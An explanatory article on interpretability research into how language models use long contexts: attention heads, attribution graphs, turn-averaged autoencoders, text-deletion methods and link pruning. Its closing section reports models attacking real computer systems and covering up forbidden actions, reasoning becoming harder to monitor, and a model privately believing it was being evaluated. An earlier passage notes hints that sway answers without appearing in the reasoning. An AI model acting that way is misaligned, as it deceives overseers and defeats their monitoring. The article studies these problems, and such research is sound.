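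None of the texts that most strongly activated this head were multiple-choice questions. In other texts, it helped the model label the sentiment of a passage or name a speaker in a dialogue. In each case, it read content that other parts of the model had marked as relevant and copied something stored there. The features differed each time, but the head's key weights mapped them to similar directions. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test. The head does select the correct answer in the World War II prompt, but that is too narrow a description of what it does in general.

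Another head does have several functions. Earlier work had found that it helps measure the width of a line of text. It also connects the fragments of long words, and the two tokens of a year such as "1" and "776". Feature pairs from individual examples suggested that it connects the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, so an attribution that is correct on every example a researcher checks can still fail to predict a new one.

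A third head tends to attend to the item that doesn't belong. In 98 percent of 185 sentences that wrongly listed one foreign city among a country's cities, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. But its behaviour was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "a real laugh".

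The word "a" has no obvious connection to Ivory Coast, but an earlier head had read "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at the position of "a". The later head responded to the mismatch between those features and Ivory Coast. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The token a head reads can therefore carry information from an earlier token, and explaining why the head reads it means tracing that earlier step as well. Luger and colleagues note that researchers have done less work on heads that often read over long distances, where such steps could be much harder to find.

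## Tracing causes through long contexts

In the Zambia example, explaining one head's attention required tracing an earlier step. A long conversation has far more places where such a step could occur, and the number of candidate steps grows faster than the length of the text.

### What grows with length

A text with $N$ tokens has $N(N+1)/2$ pairs in which a position reads itself or an earlier one. The 14-token "Aunt Sally" prompt has 105 pairs, and a text of 100,000 tokens has 5 billion, with a separate attention weight for each pair in every head. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, calculate that one head's full grid of weights takes 20 gigabytes at that length. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers of eight heads, so all its grids would take 5.4 terabytes. (Rosser and colleagues give 3.84 terabytes, but 272 grids of 20 gigabytes come to more.)

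Models can still process long texts because common software computes the attention grid in small blocks and discards each block after use. Researchers who want to inspect the attention patterns need those discarded blocks.

Attribution graphs have a similar problem. If $k$ features are active at each position in each of $L$ layers, the graph has about $N \times L \times k$ nodes. With 250 tokens, four layers and 128 features, that is 128,000 nodes. If each feature can influence any feature in a later layer at the same or a later position, there are about 3 billion possible edges.

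Researchers also have to work out what the nodes mean. They usually label a neuron or feature by looking at the tokens where it is most active and the words it directly promotes there. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, call this locality bias, because the cause of the activation may be much earlier in the text and its effect much later. They took 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, found the passages that activated each one most, and used gradients to divide the activation among the preceding tokens. The last eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three of the model's 32 layers.

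This fits the Google DeepMind team's guess about early layers. But neurons in early layers can still affect predictions at later positions. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction. Arora and colleagues cut every passage to 128 tokens, so their results can't show how much neurons depend on text thousands of tokens back.

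### Features for whole turns

One way to shrink a graph is to use one set of features for each turn in a conversation, meaning one message from the user or the model. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, do this by averaging the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn $T$:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} x_t$$

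They then train an ordinary sparse autoencoder to reconstruct $\bar{x}$ instead of the stream at each token. If the 250 tokens above form ten turns, the graph has $10 \times 4 \times 128 = 5{,}120$ nodes and about 5 million possible edges.

Averaging removes what varies from token to token, such as individual words, and keeps what stays the same throughout the turn, such as its topic or tone. In one test, the model had wrongly written that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for wrong answers to such puzzles. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, and none indicated that the answer was wrong.

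Averaging features over a turn also loses detail that helps tell turns apart. When a language model had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 percent of the time with the best per-token list. The model still chose the turn-averaged list 88 percent of the time when it judged which of two lists described a turn more completely.

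This makes averaging a poor choice for finding a cause that lies in a single sentence. A ten-token passage in a document of 27,000 tokens makes up less than 0.04 percent of the average. Der and colleagues found that their features identified the topics of two documents of about that length, but that is a different task. They also acknowledge that models may concentrate information at certain tokens, such as periods, while the average weights every token equally.

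#### Edges between turns

To build a graph, Der and colleagues need to estimate how much a feature $A$ in one turn influences a feature $B$ in a later layer, in the same turn or a later one. The weight of the edge is

$$W_{A\to B} = \frac{1}{|T_A|}\sum_{t \in T_A} \alpha_{A,t}\,(\hat{d}_A \cdot g_t)$$

Here $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the activation of $A$, and $\hat{d}_A$ is the direction that $A$ represents. In the turn-averaged version, $\alpha_{A,t}$ is the same for the whole turn. The gradient $g_t$ measures how sensitive $B$'s average input is to a small change in the stream at token $t$.

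Suppose $A$ has an activation of 5 in a turn of four tokens. Adding one unit of $A$ at each token separately would raise $B$'s average input by 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. These effects average 0.2, so the edge has a weight of $5 \times 0.2 = 1$. If the second effect were −0.6 instead, the weight would be zero even though the first two tokens both affect $B$. Opposite effects can cancel within a turn, just as they can when a circuit ignores token positions.

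#### Which instruction affected the reply?

Der and colleagues tested the graphs on a system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Theirs had 12 paragraphs with unrelated instructions, such as working through maths problems step by step or declining to give recipes. They asked Qwen2.5-7B eight questions, each related to one paragraph, and calculated what share of the system prompt's total attribution came from that paragraph. They compared it with the share for a neutral request to write a few sentences to the reader. The table shows the results in percent, with the rise in percentage points:

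| Subject of the question | Share with the neutral request | Rise, turn-averaged | Rise, per-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's name and creator | 20.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Feeling hopeless | 6.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Multiplication | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| An election | 8.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| An event after the training cutoff | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A pasta recipe | 9.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| A sonnet | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
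| Fish near coral reefs | 13.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The shares come from the turn-averaged graphs. A third type of autoencoder, which learned both kinds of feature, gave almost the same rises, from 0.4 to 1.9 points.

The relevant paragraph gained attribution in all eight cases, which would happen by chance only once in 256 times if rises and falls were equally likely. But the gains are tiny. On the multiplication question, the paragraph about maths had 7 percent of the attribution, less than the 8.3 percent it would have if all 12 paragraphs counted equally, so someone with only that question's graph would not pick it out. The results also include only the relevant paragraph's change, so another paragraph may have gained more. Deleting the paragraph about maths and asking the question again would show more directly whether it affected the reply.

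In a second case, Der and colleagues traced a 14-turn conversation in which the model first refused, then complied and finally produced repetitive nonsense. Even with turn averaging, the graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Automatic pruning left about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, and the researchers assembled a small graph from these by hand. It linked the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and that feature to earlier turns about nuclear weapons. With per-token features, the same procedure led to chemical names and the data format JSON. The turn-averaged explanation is easier to believe, but the researchers did not check whether changing the override feature stopped the nonsense.

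#### Predictions get worse as conversations get longer

The researchers tested individual edges in 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. For each conversation, they built three kinds of graph and took the 40 strongest edges from each, which makes 36,000 interventions in total. For each edge, they added one unit of the source feature at every token in its turn and measured the change in the target feature. The predicted direction was almost always right. The predicted sizes correlated with the measured ones, though less strongly for turn-averaged features than for the other two kinds.

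The correlations fell as conversations got longer, and even six turns is a short conversation. Der and colleagues attribute the fall to higher-order effects, including interactions between components, that a gradient doesn't capture and that accumulate over longer texts. If they are right, attribution graphs become less accurate on the long texts where they are most needed.

Part of the fall in the correlations may come from comparing edge weights with measured changes in this way. In the four-token example, adding one unit of $A$ at every token raises $B$ by 0.8, the sum of the four effects. If a turn had 400 tokens and the same average effect of 0.2, the edge weight would still be 1, but the measured change would be 80. Even in a perfectly linear model, edge weights and measured changes would not match across turns of different lengths, and longer conversations have more of these turns.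 Dividing each measured change by the length of the turn and multiplying it by the feature's activation would remove this mismatch. If the correlations still fell, the researchers' explanation would be more convincing.

Two other scores rose with length. They measure how much of the graph runs through interpretable features instead of error nodes. A graph for a longer conversation can therefore look more complete while its edges predict the effects of interventions less well.

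### Deleting and rewriting text

Researchers can trace causes without the internal graph by changing the input text and observing the model's answer. The simplest version deletes one passage at a time, but this misses redundant passages. If a report states a figure twice, deleting either statement alone leaves the answer unchanged.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each sentence in the context affects a language model's reply. It deletes random sets of sentences and records how likely the model is to give its original reply after each deletion. It then fits a linear model that gives each sentence a weight, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. If only a few sentences matter, a few dozen runs can be enough, however many components the language model has.

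Suppose a score is 4 when sentences A and B are both present and 0 when both are missing, and each random deletion has a 50% chance of removing each sentence. If one sentence is enough for the full score, A adds 4 only when B is missing, so its average effect is 2. If both are needed, A adds 4 only when B is present, so its average effect is again 2. The average is also 2 if each sentence adds 2 on its own. Random deletion therefore finds both sentences in all three cases, but it gives them the same weights whether they are duplicates, depend on each other or have effects that add up.

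Deleting text can also leave a prompt that no longer makes sense, which is similar to the problem with zero ablation. Replacing a passage with a plausible alternative is closer to resample ablation.

#### Text the model has already written

Causes are harder to trace when a model reasons before answering, because its own text becomes part of the context. Suppose a long contract sets a late fee of 2 percent, and the user asks for the fee on a $2,000 invoice. The model writes "The late fee is 2 percent" and then answers "$40". If we delete the clause but keep the model's sentence, the answer will probably still be "$40". If we delete the clause and have the model reason again from the start, it can no longer find the fee.

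The sentence the model wrote is a mediator, in the same sense as an attention head. Deleting the clause while keeping that sentence fixed measures the clause's direct effect, which is close to zero here, while deleting the clause and letting the model write a new sentence measures the total effect. Shan and colleagues found the same pattern inside Qwen3-8B in their counting experiment.

This affects ContextCite too, since it scores a fixed reply. Once a reply contains "under a blue flower", the next word is very likely to be "pot", even if the source is removed. The score for the whole reply therefore depends mostly on the words where the model could plausibly have produced something else.

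In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues measured how single sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. They cut the reasoning just before a sentence, had the model continue many times, and compared the answers with those it reached when they kept the sentence. They ignored continuations that began with a sentence that meant the same as the one they had removed. If 80 percent of continuations reach a certain answer with the sentence and 30 percent without it, the sentence has a large effect. The sentences with the largest effects tended to make a plan or reconsider an earlier step, while routine calculations had smaller effects.

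The model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, which hides the idea's effect just as self-repair hides the effect of an ablated head. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stopped coming back. Planning statements were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects. The researchers also gave models hints that changed their answers but never appeared in their reasoning. Reasoning written with the hint still favoured the hinted answer after the hint was removed from the prompt. The hint had evidently influenced many small choices of wording, so no single sentence would have revealed it.

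These experiments need a lot of computing power. With 300 sentences of reasoning, 100 continuations from each and an average of 5,000 tokens per continuation, the model has to write 150 million tokens.

Text interventions show where in the context a cause is, but not which components carry its effect or how many. If deleting the late-fee clause changes the answer, a few retrieval heads may have copied "2 percent", or hundreds of heads may each have contributed a little. Information from the clause may have reached the final position directly or through a comma several pages later.

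The two approaches work best together. In a real document, researchers could delete passages to find which one matters, then block the retrieval heads' attention to that passage to test whether its effect passes through them.

### Keeping only the strongest attention links

A third approach stays inside the model but discards most of the links between tokens. Draye and colleagues trained models to use fewer links, while Rosser and colleagues prune an ordinary model's links as it runs. Their method, Stream, works in three steps:

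1. Divide the text into blocks, for example of 32 tokens, which is roughly a sentence.
2. For each block, search the earlier text for the $k$ blocks with the highest attention scores. The search starts with $k$ long stretches, splits each in half, keeps the best $k$ halves and repeats this until each is a single block.
3. Run the model with only these links, and look for the smallest $k$ at which it still produces the same next two tokens.

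Each round halves the stretches, so a text of 100,000 tokens needs at most 12 rounds. Memory use grows in proportion to the text's length, and computing time grows only slightly faster. To save time, the search checks only the first block of each half, so it can discard a stretch whose only relevant block is further along.

Stream removed 97 to 99 percent of the links on reasoning texts of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens written by a small DeepSeek model. On needle tests in Gemma 3 1B, it removed 90 to 96 percent, and the link to the needle was still clearly visible. Removing 99 percent can still leave many links, because one head has about 50 million on a text of 10,000 tokens, and 1 percent of them is 500,000.

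Two matching tokens are also a weak test of whether the pruned model still works. Rosser and colleagues report that once two tokens match, the model usually recovers its whole output. But in a separate test with fixed amounts of pruning, it began to miss needles near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens. Later blocks can link to more earlier text, so keeping the same number of links for every block removes a larger share of the later blocks' links.

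The accuracy that remains after pruning also depends on the task. *The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six pruning methods on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, with tasks ranging from finding a few values to listing the ten most common words, which requires information from the whole text. Neither of the two main ways of pruning links while a model reads its input worked well on every task. Models could do without a larger share of the links on longer texts, but the number they still needed could be larger too. For example, keeping 10 percent of 16,000 tokens leaves 1,600 for each position to read, while keeping 5 percent of 128,000 leaves 6,400.

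#### Enough links, but perhaps not the right ones

Even if a pruned model answers perfectly, the remaining links may not be the ones the full model relied on. Suppose a head gives 30 percent of its attention to one block and spreads the other 70 percent over 1,000 blocks that all support the same answer. If we keep only the first block, the softmax gives it all the attention and the answer stays the same. The remaining link then looks like the whole explanation, although most of the original signal came from the 1,000 blocks we removed.

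Redundancy causes the same error, because when two passages contain the same fact, the smallest set of links that preserves the answer needs only one of them. Faithfulness tests of circuits have the same weakness. Stream also selects links by attention score, so it keeps links to attention sinks, which contribute little.

Rosser and colleagues state that they make no causal claims for Stream and that it leaves out MLP layers and the residual stream. They do compare two settings on a text of 1,000 tokens, where the model found the needle with $k=6$ and failed with $k=3$. Subtracting one set of links from the other left two routes from the needle to the output, one of them through intermediate blocks that may be relays. But the comparison changes links in many heads at once, so some of the differences may be unrelated to the needle.

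A stronger test would do the reverse and remove only the selected links from the full model. If the model still answered correctly, the selected links would be sufficient but not necessary. Removing the same number of other links with similar attention weights would provide a control.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was putting less effort into complete explanations of how models work. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith and colleagues describe that change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as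 a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on practical problems.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that a complete account has proved difficult. Another is that Anthropic increasingly needs to investigate specific incidents, including ones in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and which parts of a long context led to its decision. Deleting passages or building a turn-level graph could help to answer the second question without a full account of the mechanism.

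Lindsey also expects that reading a model's written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Unwritten reasoning would also weaken methods that resample sentences, because they can't delete a step that the model never writes down.

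The team has made more progress with tools that translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from that description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

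Such a description can summarise what a model has gathered from a long context without listing thousands of features. But like a probe, it shows what information is present at one point, not where it came from or whether the model used it. Training rewards only an accurate reconstruction of the activation, so the description could contain plausible but false details. To find out whether a belief about being evaluated changed the model's behaviour, researchers would still have to alter the activation and see whether the behaviour changes.
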